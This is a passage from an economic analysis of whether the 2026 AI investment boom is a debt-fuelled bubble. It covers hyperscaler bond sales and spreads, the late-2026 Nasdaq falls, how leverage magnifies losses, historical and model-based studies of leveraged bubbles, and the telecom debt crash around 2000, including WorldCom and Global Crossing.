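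The two sources probably counted the orders at different moments, though neither confirms this. Banks running a sale often open with a generous yield, wait for orders to build up, and then cut the yield, which leads some investors to withdraw. The higher figure would then be close to the peak, and the lower one would be what remained at the end. A fixed difference in method is less likely, because it should make the same source higher every time, and for Amazon's March sale AlphaSense's figure was the higher one, at 3.4 against 3.2. Both sources show a drop in demand, but one shows a drop of more than half and the other about a fifth. Slok's "below 2" is hard to reconcile with the smaller drop.

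Lenders also charged more. Murugaboopathy compared the median spreads on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle:

| Time until repayment | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 basis points | 40 basis points |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 basis points | 60 basis points |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 basis points | 118 basis points |

Increases of that size would matter little to a company like Amazon, but they were larger around individual bond sales. To sell its longest bonds in July, Amazon offered 18 to 21 basis points more than its existing debt paid, and hyperscaler spreads widened by 6 to 15 basis points on the day of the sale. By the end of the month, 78 of the 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 were trading at higher yields than at issue, which left their buyers with losses on paper. The median increase in yield was about 22 basis points, though that figure includes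 any rise in government yields.

This doesn't necessarily mean that lenders feared default. Amazon alone had sold $92 billion of bonds since January, and a fund that already owns a lot of one company's debt will want a higher yield to buy more, however safe the company is. JPMorgan's strategists blamed the wider spreads on the accelerating supply of bonds. Bank of America wrote that investors were "pushing back" but didn't consider the resistance very significant yet. SpaceX was the exception, since its bonds traded at yields comparable to those of junk bonds.

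Lenders become worried in the stage Kindleberger called distress, and July was at most a mild, early case of it. Borrowers in that stage struggle to find money at all, but lenders still offered Amazon at least $1.60 for every dollar it wanted to borrow.

### Chinn's three-quarter lag

Chinn focused more on what companies would do if share prices kept falling than on the prices themselves. In 2000 the stock market peaked at the end of the first quarter, but business investment, or company spending on buildings, equipment and software, kept growing until the fourth quarter and then declined.

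He reasoned that if the AI boom kept the same timetable and shares had peaked on 29 May 2026, investment would peak in the first quarter of 2027. He overlaid the path of investment around 2000 on the current one, shifting it by 105 quarters to align the two peaks, and compared the result with professional forecasts. The forecasters expected investment to keep growing, but the shifted path turned down almost immediately.

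Chinn himself doubted the analogy. He pointed out that most of the Magnificent Seven had been able to fund their investment from retained earnings and were only now turning to the debt markets. A company that funds its own buildings can ignore a falling share price for longer than one that needs new investors every year. Even where the companies are alike, a lag seen in one episode is weak evidence about the next. Chinn also wrote that the index might recover, and claimed no special expertise beyond having lived through the dot-com boom.

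If the AI boom was following the timetable of 2000, spending should still have been rising in late 2026, so the spending figures for that period cannot settle much.

### August to December

Spending kept rising. Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, compared with capital spending of $43.2 billion in the first. Thoelcke reported that Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the three months to the end of August, more than three times as much as a year earlier. AI borrowing also continued into the autumn.

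Share prices also recovered from the July falls. The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October, and the Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, peaked the same month at 31,361. If Chinn's lag is counted from an October peak, investment should turn down in the third quarter of 2027 instead of the first.

A much more serious fall followed. Third-quarter results showed that spending on AI had turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and several opponents of new data centers won seats in the November elections, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also left abruptly. On Friday 20 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.3 percent to 22,618, below where it had started the year. The Associated Press' *Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026) reported that the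 S&P 500 lost 3.7 percent, leaving it more than 10 percent below its October record. An index of chip shares fell 17.1 percent that week, its worst since 2001, according to Faisal's *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (2026).

Investors call a fall of 20 percent from a peak a bear market. According to Lange (2026), in *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*, the Nasdaq 100 fell below that threshold during trading on 20 November but closed just above it. The index reached the threshold again on 25 November, when the total loss since October exceeded $8.5 trillion, but recovered most of that day's fall by the close.

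The AI developer Anthropic went public at $83 a share and began trading on Thursday 19 November. The shares jumped at first, lost 8.5 percent on the Friday and fell below the offer price the following Tuesday. Capital Group had expected AI startups to go public eventually, and had compared that moment to the listing of Global Crossing, a 1990s network builder that went bankrupt. The disappointing share price fits that comparison, but Anthropic did find buyers in the worst week for the S&P 500 since April 2025, which companies seldom manage in a panic.

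The recovery was quick but incomplete. Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent on the Monday after Huang returned to his job. By 1 December the Nasdaq Composite was back at 24,800, almost 10 percent above its low, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

Three days later it lost 2.4 percent. Press reports had put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below the company's target. Oracle, which has a $300 billion data center contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5 percent and CoreWeave 12 percent, Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* reported. The Austrian news agency APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026) gave the Nasdaq 100's close as 26,895, which was 14 percent below its peak.

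July's profit-taking was followed by new records within three months, not by panic. November came closer, but the selling was too selective to count as a panic in Kindleberger's sense, since people rushing for cash don't usually distinguish between companies. Six chip companies accounted for more than 60 percent of the Nasdaq 100's decline, and Nvidia, which had its own leadership crisis, for about 23 percent. On 20 November the cereal maker General Mills gained 3.7 percent. Even on 4 December, when OpenAI's figures lowered the share prices of companies that depend on it, Anthropic's shares rose 4.1 percent.

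The November fall may or may not have been the start of something worse, and there were precedents for both outcomes in the dot-com years. The fall was smaller than the one in 1998, which came before the steepest part of the boom. It was also smaller than the first plunge of 2000, which was followed by a much stronger rally than the one in late November.

### Could anything have refuted the July reading?

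Brewer gave neither a date nor a price, so no movement in share prices over the five months to December could have proved him wrong. If the Nasdaq had doubled, he could have said that euphoria had further to run, as it did in 1999. If it had halved, that would have been the panic, and a slow decline would have been the gentle deflation he hoped for. Share prices actually dipped, rose to a record and then fell more sharply, which also fits his forecast because he had allowed for bouts of profit-taking within the euphoria.

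More detailed lists don't solve this by themselves. On 15 November the newsletter writer Lango (2026), in *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, found that 7 of his 13 warning signals were present. He concluded that the boom was late in its cycle but had not peaked, which could at least be checked against later events. As of early December, the boom's peak was still in October, more than five weeks before he wrote.

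In June, the research firm Capital Economics also thought the rally was near its final stages, Fortune (2026) reported. It forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2026 at 8,250 and then fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027. The index closed at 7,297 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). It would have to rise 13 percent in less than four weeks to reach 8,250, so the first part of the forecast has almost certainly failed. The second part could still prove correct, and would require a fall of only 11 percent from the December level.

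The investment firm GMO (2026) judged the stage of the boom by observable signs instead of dates. In January it wrote that at a major bubble top, the most speculative shares usually collapse, high-quality shares clearly outperform, and the broad market often rises more slowly. It saw none of these signs yet. By December there was a fair case that the first had appeared, given what had happened to SpaceX in the summer and CoreWeave in December.

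Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash, a fall of at least 40 percent within two years, could make Brewer's claim just as definite. To meet that definition from its October peak, the Nasdaq 100 would have to fall below about 18,800 by October 2028, another 30 percent below its 4 December level. If it doesn't, the July warning was wrong about the crash, or at least about how close it was.

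Brewer could reasonably reply that he was describing how fragile the market was, not forecasting its path. But that would make the stages nearly irrelevant, because the fragility would have to come from the debt, and a company's debts are the same size whether the market is called euphoric or merely booming.

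## How borrowing enlarges a boom and a bust

Brewer's third premise is that a bubble doesn't need debt, but debt exaggerates it. Part of this is arithmetic, because borrowing multiplies an owner's gains and losses. It is harder to show that borrowing makes a bust worse for everyone taken together, because that depends on what borrowers and lenders do once prices start to fall.

### The same building with and without a loan

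Suppose two investors each buy a building for $100. One pays the whole price in cash. The other puts in $20 and borrows $80. If she stops paying, the lender can take the building but nothing else she owns.

| Value of the building | Cash buyer's gain or loss | Borrower's remaining stake | Borrower's gain or loss | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $115 | +15% | $35 | +75% | None |
| $85 | −15% | $5 | −75% | None |
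| $70 | −30% | $0 | −100% | $10 |

Suppose an investor buys a $100 building with $20 of her own money and an $80 loan. Her percentage gain or loss is five times the change in the building's value, until her stake is gone. A 15 percent fall wipes out three-quarters of her money and raises her leverage from 80 to 94 percent of the building's value, although she hasn't borrowed any more. A 30 percent fall wipes out her whole stake and costs the lender $10.

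In that last case, the building loses $30 in value with or without the loan. The cash buyer bears the whole loss, while the borrower loses $20 and her lender $10. So far, debt has changed who bears the loss but not its size.

The loan magnifies income too. If the building earns $8 a year in rent, the cash buyer makes 8 percent. At 5 percent interest, the borrower pays the lender $4 and keeps $4, which is 20 percent of what she put in. If the rent falls by half, the cash buyer still makes 4 percent and the borrower makes nothing.

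### How the loss grows

Borrowing first enlarges the boom. An investor with $100 can buy one $100 building outright, or five by borrowing $80 for each. If many investors buy five, the extra demand pushes prices up.

Higher prices then support more borrowing, which adds to demand. When the building rises to $120, the borrower's stake doubles to $40. If a lender will still lend 80 percent of a property's value, that stake can support $200 of property. The $20 rise in price therefore lets the borrower buy another $80 worth, entirely with new debt.

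The same rule can force her to sell when prices fall. If the property's value drops to $85, her stake is only $5, which supports $25 of property. A lender who can enforce the 80 percent limit can demand that she sell $60 worth, four times the fall in price. People who borrow to buy shares often face such demands, known as margin calls. Buyers of a large company's ordinary bonds usually have no right to make them, so a fall in the value of a hyperscaler's data centers doesn't by itself force it to sell any.

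Interest puts pressure on a borrower even if the lender can't demand repayment early. A company that built with its own cash can get through a bad year by paying its shareholders less, but a company with debts still has to pay the interest, and may need to cut investment or staff to do so. Its suppliers then lose revenue, and some of them have debts too.

The danger is greatest when a loan falls due, because large borrowers usually replace old debt with new. Suppose the $80 loan matures while the building is worth $85. A lender who will finance 80 percent of the value offers $68, so the borrower has to find the other $12. In a market panic, lenders may offer nothing. The borrower can then fail even though the building is worth more than the debt and the tenants are paying their rent. Long bonds postpone this problem; the 30-year bonds that Meta sold in October 2025 won't need replacing until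 2055.

A borrower who can't refinance has to sell, often at a fire-sale price, meaning less than the asset is worth to its best user. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) why specialized assets are especially vulnerable. The best users of such an asset are its owner's competitors, and whatever ruined the owner has probably left those competitors short of money too. For example, a rack of AI chips might be worth $60 to another AI developer but only $30 to a university. If every developer is short of cash, the university gets the rack for about $30. Lenders may then value similar racks at $30, including those of companies that have never missed a payment.

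Part of that loss is a transfer to the university, which got a bargain. The economy as a whole is poorer only to the extent that the chips now do less useful work.

If the sale doesn't raise enough money, the borrower defaults and the lender takes a loss. Nineteenth-century American railroads borrowed heavily to build new lines. According to EconoFact, when they offered more bonds than investors wanted, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed.

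Banks spread losses particularly widely because they borrow heavily themselves. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and $8 of its own capital, and regulators require capital equal to at least 8 percent of loans. If $2 of the loans go bad, the bank has $6 of capital left, enough for only $75 of loans. Unless it can raise new capital, it has to cut its remaining $98 of lending by $23. Much of that cut falls on households and companies that had nothing to do with the boom. Such lending cuts are the clearest way that debt can increase the total loss rather than just divide it.

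### What followed earlier bubbles

In *Leveraged bubbles*, the best-known historical test, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) examined housing and share prices in 17 countries over 140 years. They counted a rise as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices climbed unusually far above their trend and then fell by more than 15 percent within three years. Like Kindleberger's, this definition works only in hindsight, but it suits a study of what happens after a bubble bursts. They sorted the bubbles by whether credit had grown faster than normal for the country, then compared the recessions that followed.

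One version of their estimates covers 1870 to 2012. It gives these paths for output per person, measured against its level just before the recession:

| What came before the recession | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bubble | −1.9% | +0.5% | +3.2% | +5.4% | +6.6% |
| Share bubble, little credit | −1.8% | −1.6% | +0.6% | +2.5% | +5.3% |
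| Share bubble, much credit | −1.8% | −1.1% | −0.3% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Housing bubble, little credit | −2.2% | −0.8% | +0.5% | +2.3% | +4.6% |

After a share bubble with rapid credit growth, output was still slightly below its previous level in the third year. By the fifth year, it was about 4 percentage points behind an ordinary recovery, compared with 1.3 points after a share bubble with little credit.

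This is the pattern to expect if Brewer's premise is right, but credit accounts for a smaller share of the damage over all five years than in the fifth year alone. Lost output over the five years totaled about 13 percent of one year's income after share bubbles with a lot of credit and 8 percent, nearly two-thirds as much, after those with little.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 8 percent figure has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it could be zero. This may be why Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles* describes the study as finding that share bubbles without credit don't make recessions measurably worse. But the figure could equally well be 13 percent, in which case credit would make no difference.

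The evidence is stronger for housing. Economies that had a housing bubble fed by credit took an average of five years to recover fully from the recession, according to Equitable Growth. A home is the largest asset most families own, and they borrow more to buy one than they would to buy shares. When house prices fall, millions of households cut their spending at once.

Markus Brunnermeier, Simon Rother and Isabel Schnabel studied almost thirty years of data on individual banks in *Asset Price Bubbles and Systemic Risk* (2020). They found that the risk banks posed to the financial system rose while a bubble was growing and rose further when it burst. The size of the increase depended heavily on the bank. For banks with unfavorable characteristics, the increase in a typical property bust was almost 70 percent of the median level of risk. The most important of these characteristics was large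 size. This fits the bank example above, in which the damage depends on how much capital the lender has to absorb its losses.

### Bank loans and company bonds

The study by Jordà and colleagues defines credit as all bank lending in the economy, regardless of borrower or purpose. It excludes lending by other institutions, according to a passage quoted in Macrosynergy's *The toxic combination of leverage and bubbles*. Mortgages made up less than 20 percent of this bank lending in the 1920s and nearly 60 percent by the Great Recession. A hyperscaler's bonds wouldn't be counted unless a bank had bought them.

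The amounts are roughly comparable. Bank credit rose from an average of 61 percent of annual output in 1980 to 114 percent in 2010, or by nearly 2 percentage points a year. Goldman's count of $489 billion in AI-related borrowing up to late July 2026 equals about 1.5 percent of American annual output. That count covers one industry and doesn't subtract repayments, while the bank figure covers all borrowers and subtracts them. Still, AI borrowing is now large enough to matter to the wider economy.

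But company debt seems to do less lasting harm than household debt. In *Zombies at Large?* (2022), Jordà, Schularick, Taylor and Martin Kornejew studied business loans separately from other credit and found that booms in business credit typically had no lasting effect on the economy. The damage was greater where slow or inefficient bankruptcy procedures kept failing companies in business. This result is more relevant to AI debt than the one about housing, and it weakens premise 3 considerably.

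One reason for the difference is that a bankruptcy court can write down a company's debts and hand its buildings and machines to new owners within a year or two, while a household that owes more on its mortgage than its home is worth may cut back on spending for a decade. The lenders also differ. If a pension fund holds $100 of bonds and loses $2, its members are $2 poorer, but no capital requirement forces the fund to withdraw another $23 from other borrowers. Bond funds whose investors can demand their money back are less stable, because withdrawals may force them to sell bonds in a falling market.

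So a hyperscaler that defaulted on its bonds could cause its bondholders enormous losses without causing a crisis like the one in 2008. The comparison would be more accurate if the losses fell on highly leveraged lenders. Some AI debt does reach banks indirectly, through funds that borrow from them.

### Why competitors may build too much

These studies take the boom as given. *The AI investment race* (2026) tries to explain why companies would invest too much, and what borrowing adds. The economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul published it as a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper on 14 July, three days after Brewer's article. In his model, AI companies compete in a "winner-take-most" market, where a few will end up with most of the revenue.

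A textbook contest illustrates the basic logic, although it is much simpler than his model. Several firms compete for a prize worth V. Each spends some amount x, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, X. A firm's expected profit is then:

expected profit = V × (x ÷ X) − x

Each firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to the prize money it can expect. That extra prize money is V × (X − x) ÷ X² for each dollar spent. Setting it equal to one, for n identical firms whose spending adds up to X = n × x, gives:

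spending per firm = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

total spending = V × (n − 1) ÷ n

Two firms competing for a $100 billion prize would spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion in total. Five firms would spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total. Each of the five would have a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $20 billion, so its expected profit would be $4 billion. If each spent only $1 billion, their chances would be the same and each could expect a profit of $19 billion. But any one of them could then improve its chances cheaply by spending more, so the low spending wouldn't last.

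The prize in this contest is fixed, so almost all the spending is wasted. AI investment differs because more data centers also produce more computing that customers want. Suppose five firms have invested $20 billion each and share $130 billion of revenue in proportion to their capacity, so each earns $26 billion. One of them invests another $10 billion, which raises the whole industry's revenue by $4 billion. That firm now has 27 percent of the capacity and earns $36.5 billion, or $10.5 billion more than before. The investment was worth making for the firm because it gained more than the $10 billion it spent, but $6.5 billion of that gain came from its competitors.

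Now suppose demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when computing gets cheaper, and the same investment raises industry revenue by only $1 billion. The benefit to the industry has fallen by three-quarters, but the firm still gains $9.7 billion, so its reason for building is almost as strong.

*The AI investment race* reaches a similar result with more realistic numbers from company accounts and disclosed deals. In its baseline, which it calls conservative, AI companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, meaning the amount justified by the technology's benefits to society. Where demand is less elastic, they invest about three times the efficient amount. If those ratios applied to the $750 billion of capital spending projected for the hyperscalers in 2026, the efficient amount would be $500 billion in the first case and $250 billion in the second.

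### What debt adds to the race

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, rivalry causes over-investment, and even companies with plenty of cash would be prone to it. Debt causes harm through timing and fire sales.

Companies want a head start, and borrowing and circular financing let them commit money to data centers before anyone knows how much the technology will earn, which makes a bust more likely. If revenue disappoints, indebted companies have to sell specialized hardware to others in trouble for the same reason, and the resulting losses grow with the debt. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and in the model only a strong improvement in what the technology can produce keeps the boom going.

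This goes further than Brewer, who said that debt makes a bust worse but not that it makes one more likely. But the paper assumes that AI hardware is hard to resell in a bust, so its model was bound to show larger losses with more debt. The model can help trace how this happens and estimate the size of the effect, but unlike the historical studies, it isn't independent evidence.

The paper also tests what would happen if one company got into trouble. Its losses could spread through a chain of investors, lenders and suppliers, especially if a few companies had most of the connections. Suppose a chipmaker owns 10 percent of an AI developer that has promised to buy its chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses a customer, the value of its stake and any money it lent the developer.

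Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that 55.2 percent of investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. By value, 46.4 percent of the deals between AI firms involved companies that also had a supplier relationship.

However, a loss on shares is less dangerous than a loss on a loan. If Nvidia's stake in a customer became worthless, Nvidia would be poorer, but the loss wouldn't add to its debts. A failure spreads from one company to the next only if each has enough debt that its losses push it toward default. The network test therefore matters more for indebted neoclouds than for a company with Nvidia's profits. The test also assumes that a company has failed, so it doesn't estimate how likely a failure is.

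### Doubts about the model

The assumption most open to question is that a few winners will take most of the revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all run large cloud businesses for years, and none has driven out the others. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July showed that a company with far less money could come close to the leading models. If many companies can share the market, each has less to gain from outspending the rest. Lenders may still worry, though, because competition between similar products tends to push down prices and profits.

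The efficient level of investment also can't be observed. It depends on how much more computing people will buy as prices fall, and the paper's results double under a different assumption about this. The finding that companies invest too much is therefore more reliable than the figure of 1.5. It could still be wrong if the spending brings large benefits that the companies can't charge for, such as discoveries their competitors copy. Economists usually expect companies to invest too little in research for that reason.

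Fire sales also require every likely buyer to be in trouble at once. AI chips are specialized, but a hyperscaler short of computing power could use a bankrupt neocloud's chips almost immediately, so several rich companies would bid for them if that neocloud alone had failed. The model's fire sales are more plausible if demand for AI falls short across the industry, because the hyperscalers would then have too many chips of their own.

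*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) offers a more optimistic explanation for the same spending. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match, so Wachter and Wachter interpret the spending as a sign that the firms expect a rare boom in productivity. Wachter and Wachter choose the size of that boom to match the investment.

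Both models are built to fit a very large rise in spending, so the rise can't show which is right. In one model, companies spend because they expect the technology to be profitable, while in the other, each spends partly because its competitors do. Companies could easily have both motives. Future revenue is better evidence than current investment, and in both models indebted companies will be in trouble if that revenue doesn't arrive.

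### How a bust would reach the rest of the economy

BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual economic report, applies the contest model to two scenarios. In "AI delivers", companies earn all the revenue they expect. In "AI disappoints", the technology is half as productive, and some of the financing between companies unwinds. For each scenario, the chapter calculates the industry's net surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt payments) for total investment of about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The surplus shrinks as companies invest more, and in "AI disappoints" it can turn negative. The hyperscalers' spending for 2025 and 2026 alone comes to more than $1 trillion.

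These scenarios share the contest model's assumptions, so they don't confirm it. They also cover only the industry's own losses. BIS describes several ways the damage could spread beyond the industry but doesn't estimate their combined effect.

The most direct effect of a bust would be the loss of investment itself. By some estimates, AI investment added about one percentage point to American economic growth in 2025. That contribution would disappear if spending merely stopped growing. Other countries would bear some of the loss, because American companies import much of the equipment from Asia.

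A bust can also spread through share prices. American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the dot-com years, and the value of those shares relative to income has more than doubled since 2010. A crash would therefore reduce their spending more than a similar crash once did. American shares also make up about 64 percent of a leading global index, so foreign investors would lose heavily too.

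The Nasdaq 100 lost more than $8.5 trillion in value in November 2026. By a common rule of thumb, households eventually cut their annual spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If American households had owned all those shares and the loss had lasted, they would have cut their spending by about $255 billion a year, or a little under 1 percent of the economy's output. The actual effect should be smaller, since foreigners own some of the shares and prices partly recovered within days. A loss of that size could cause a mild recession in a weak year but wouldn't cause a depression.

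Neither of these routes requires borrowing. If the hyperscalers had paid cash for every data center, a collapse in AI investment and share prices would still hurt builders, chipmakers and shareholders. Debt worsens the damage, as Brewer wrote, but much of what the BIS fears from a bust would happen without it.

Debt could spread a downturn from the hyperscalers to the weakest borrowers, the engineering and construction companies that build data centers. If the hyperscalers slowed their spending, those companies would lose revenue they need for their own debt payments. The cost of insuring the debt of investment-grade AI companies against default had already begun to rise.

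Trouble could then spread to borrowers outside AI. When a company's shares fall, the gap between the value of its assets and its debts usually shrinks, so lenders charge it more. Private credit funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. Some of these funds were already selling assets to repay investors who wanted their money back. Private credit funds also lend to small and medium-sized companies, which employ a large share of workers and can't easily sell bonds. Banks and insurers have money in the funds, and outsiders can't see how much of it overlaps.

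BIS staff had been calmer in January. Their bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) said the risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate", provided AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. The annual report describes the dangers at greater length but doesn't estimate their probability, so it is hard to say how much the assessment changed.

The report's historical comparisons are less informative than they look. It lists the canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom, and notes that each ended in an economy-wide recession. Like Kindleberger's cases, these booms are famous because they ended badly, so they are a biased sample. The list also doesn't separate the effects of debt from those of overbuilding or falling share prices.

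The BIS examined shares and credit together in monthly US data from January 1997 to May 2026. Spreads on corporate bonds tended to widen when shares fell, more so for junk bonds than for investment-grade ones. But it found that large falls in both markets at once were rare. It named the 2008 financial crisis and the first weeks of the pandemic in March 2020 as examples, but not the dot-com crash, which the data also cover.

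## How far the dot-com crash was a debt crash

Brewer's fourth premise is that the dot-com crash shows what happens when a debt-fuelled bubble bursts. This poorly describes the internet companies that gave the bubble its name, because most of them sold shares and borrowed little. It fits the companies that built the networks much better, because they borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars and many of them went bankrupt.

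### Websites and cables

A typical internet company of the late 1990s owned a website, some computers and a brand. It had little worth seizing if it defaulted on a loan, and often no profit to pay interest from, so it raised money by selling shares, first to venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, and later to the public. If it ran out of cash and nobody would buy more shares, it closed. Its shareholders lost their money and its staff lost their jobs, but it seldom left much unpaid debt. Amazon was unusual in borrowing, and sold $1.25 billion of bonds in 1999.

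Laying cable across a continent costs billions of dollars before any customer pays. Lenders were willing to finance it because cable is a physical asset and the traffic forecasts of the time made it look like a reliable source of income. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and attributes both to new technology and new regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

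The network builders also depended on the internet companies, which spent part of their shareholders' money on network capacity. When that money ran out, many network companies had to write off revenue because their internet customers had gone bankrupt, Michael Powell told the Senate as chairman of the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) (Powell, 2002, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*). Losses that began with the internet companies' shareholders thus reached the network companies' lenders.

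### Damodaran and Zandi

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, uses the dot-com crash in almost the opposite way to Brewer. In his view, dot-com companies funded themselves by selling shares, so the losses were confined to shareholders. AI needs huge investments in physical infrastructure, and companies are paying for much of it with debt. In a podcast covered by The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder*, he argues that a crash could therefore hurt many people who never bought an AI share.

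Brewer and Damodaran both think debt makes the AI boom more dangerous, but they contradict each other about the dot-com crash. Brewer cites it as an example of that danger, while Damodaran cites it as a crash without that danger.

Damodaran is right about the internet companies, but his contrast leaves out telecom. The network builders also needed huge investments in physical infrastructure and borrowed to pay for them. His complaint about today's lenders would have applied then too. In June 2026 he said that lenders to AI data centers had "lost the script" by relying on the growth stories told to shareholders instead of current cash flows, with CoreWeave as his main example (Benzinga, *Who Are These Lunatics?*, 2026). Rob Gensler, who managed a telecom fund at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, admitted at a public hearing on the industry's finances in 2002 that investors in the late 1990s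 had looked at revenue growth and neglected free cash flow (FCC, *En Banc Hearing*, 2002).

Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics, drew a similar distinction in December 2025. He wrote that internet companies had little debt because they relied on shares and venture capital, and "that's not the case with the AI boom". *Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat'* (Paoli, 2025) reports that he expected the ten largest AI companies to sell more than $120 billion of bonds that year. Zandi worried that the debt could quickly become a problem if the companies disappointed investors and their shares fell, though he didn't think the debt itself would bring the companies down.

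Unlike Damodaran, Zandi addressed telecom. In a follow-up post, he said AI companies were borrowing far more than internet and telecom companies had around 2000, and that he saw little sign of bank loans making up the difference (*Moody’s senior economist flags AI companies ‘mounting threat’ to the economy*, 2025).

Zandi's claim about size is doubtful for 2025. American telecom companies sold more than $500 billion of bonds between 1996 and 2001, according to Quartz. That averages at least $83 billion a year, or roughly $160 billion in 2025 prices, which is more than Zandi's $120 billion. The telecom figure may include bonds that replaced old ones, which Zandi left out, and he may also have counted fewer telecom companies.

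A wider count of AI borrowers gives him more support. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) puts bond sales by AI firms worldwide at $243 billion in 2025, three times the 2023 total. But the American economy was only about a third as large in 2001 as in 2025, so telecom's $83 billion a year was about 0.8 percent of annual output, and the $243 billion was about the same share of American output in 2025.

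By the summer of 2026, AI borrowing had overtaken telecom's. Four hyperscalers had sold $194 billion of bonds by early July. By the end of the month, Goldman's count of all AI borrowing, including loans, had reached about 1.5 percent of annual output.

Zandi's comparison with the past also depends on the choice of year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that technology companies issued $296.6 billion of debt in 2021, measured in 2025 dollars, which was more than they issued in 2025. Interest rates were much lower in 2021, so that debt cost less to carry.

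### What telecom companies borrowed and lost

Telecom companies invested more than $500 billion between 1996 and 2000. Their capital spending peaked in 2000 at about $213 billion in today's money. They raised roughly as much from selling bonds as they spent on equipment, though some of the bond money paid for takeovers and radio licenses.

Junk bonds were an important part of this. At the peak, funds that specialize in them put over 30 percent of their new money into telecom, Gensler told the FCC. He also said that American telecom companies had traditionally put about 20 percent of their revenue into capital spending, but that the share reached the high 30s at the peak. The hyperscalers' expected share for 2026 is about the same, at 38 percent. That comparison leaves out how much revenue is left after running costs, which determines how much a company can spend without borrowing.

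Powell told the Senate that by July 2002 the industry owed nearly $1 trillion by some estimates, had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years and had cut nearly 500,000 American jobs. He counted 23 bankruptcies among wired and fixed wireless companies in the previous nine months. Columbia University economist Noam (2006) puts the industry's worldwide debt at more than $1 trillion and its lost share value at $4 trillion, so Powell's debt estimate may include foreign companies.

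The largest bankruptcy was that of WorldCom, a long-distance telephone and internet company. In May 2001 it sold $11.9 billion of bonds, a record for an American company at the time. It filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002, in what the AP called the biggest corporate bankruptcy in history. It listed $107 billion of assets and $41 billion of debt, but the asset figure was unreliable because the company had committed accounting fraud.

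WorldCom's bondholders eventually received 35.7 cents on the dollar, in bonds and shares of the reorganized company. Across the telecom industry, bond investors recovered just over 20 cents. In 2001, 9.98 percent of companies with junk ratings from Moody's defaulted across all industries. Telecom accounted for more of those defaults than any other industry and remained the largest source through 2004, according to Quartz.

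This was a debt crash, but shareholders lost more than lenders. If every telecom company had defaulted on the $1 trillion of debt Powell cited and repaid 20 cents on the dollar, lenders would have lost $800 billion, or 40 percent of what shareholders had already lost.

The actual loss was smaller, because many of the largest borrowers never defaulted. The Bell companies, which ran most local telephone service in the United States, still had the highest credit ratings in the industry in October 2002. Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom also had very large debts. According to Caslon, they refinanced them, sometimes with government guarantees, issued new shares, cut investment and sold businesses. Companies with an established source of income could usually manage their debts, but new network builders had no other income if the traffic didn't come.

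### Global Crossing from start to finish

Global Crossing was one of those new builders. It was founded in March 1997 to carry internet traffic on fiber-optic cables and sold shares to the public eighteen months later, according to *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, an investment newsletter (Sharp, 2026). It used money from shareholders and lenders to build a network that reached 27 countries and more than 200 cities.

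The plan depended on how fast traffic would grow. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but people in the industry often said it was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years, rather than eightfold.

Competitors had heard the same forecasts and borrowed to build nearly identical networks. Meanwhile, better equipment raised the capacity of each fiber from about 2.5 gigabits per second to 100. Prices collapsed, and although traffic kept growing quickly, revenue didn't grow with it. The dot-com crash was also eliminating customers.

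In 2001 Global Crossing raised another $1 billion and declared its network "fully funded". It owed $12.4 billion when it failed. At an assumed interest rate of 9 percent, a year's interest on that debt would be about $1.1 billion, more than the $1 billion it raised in 2001.

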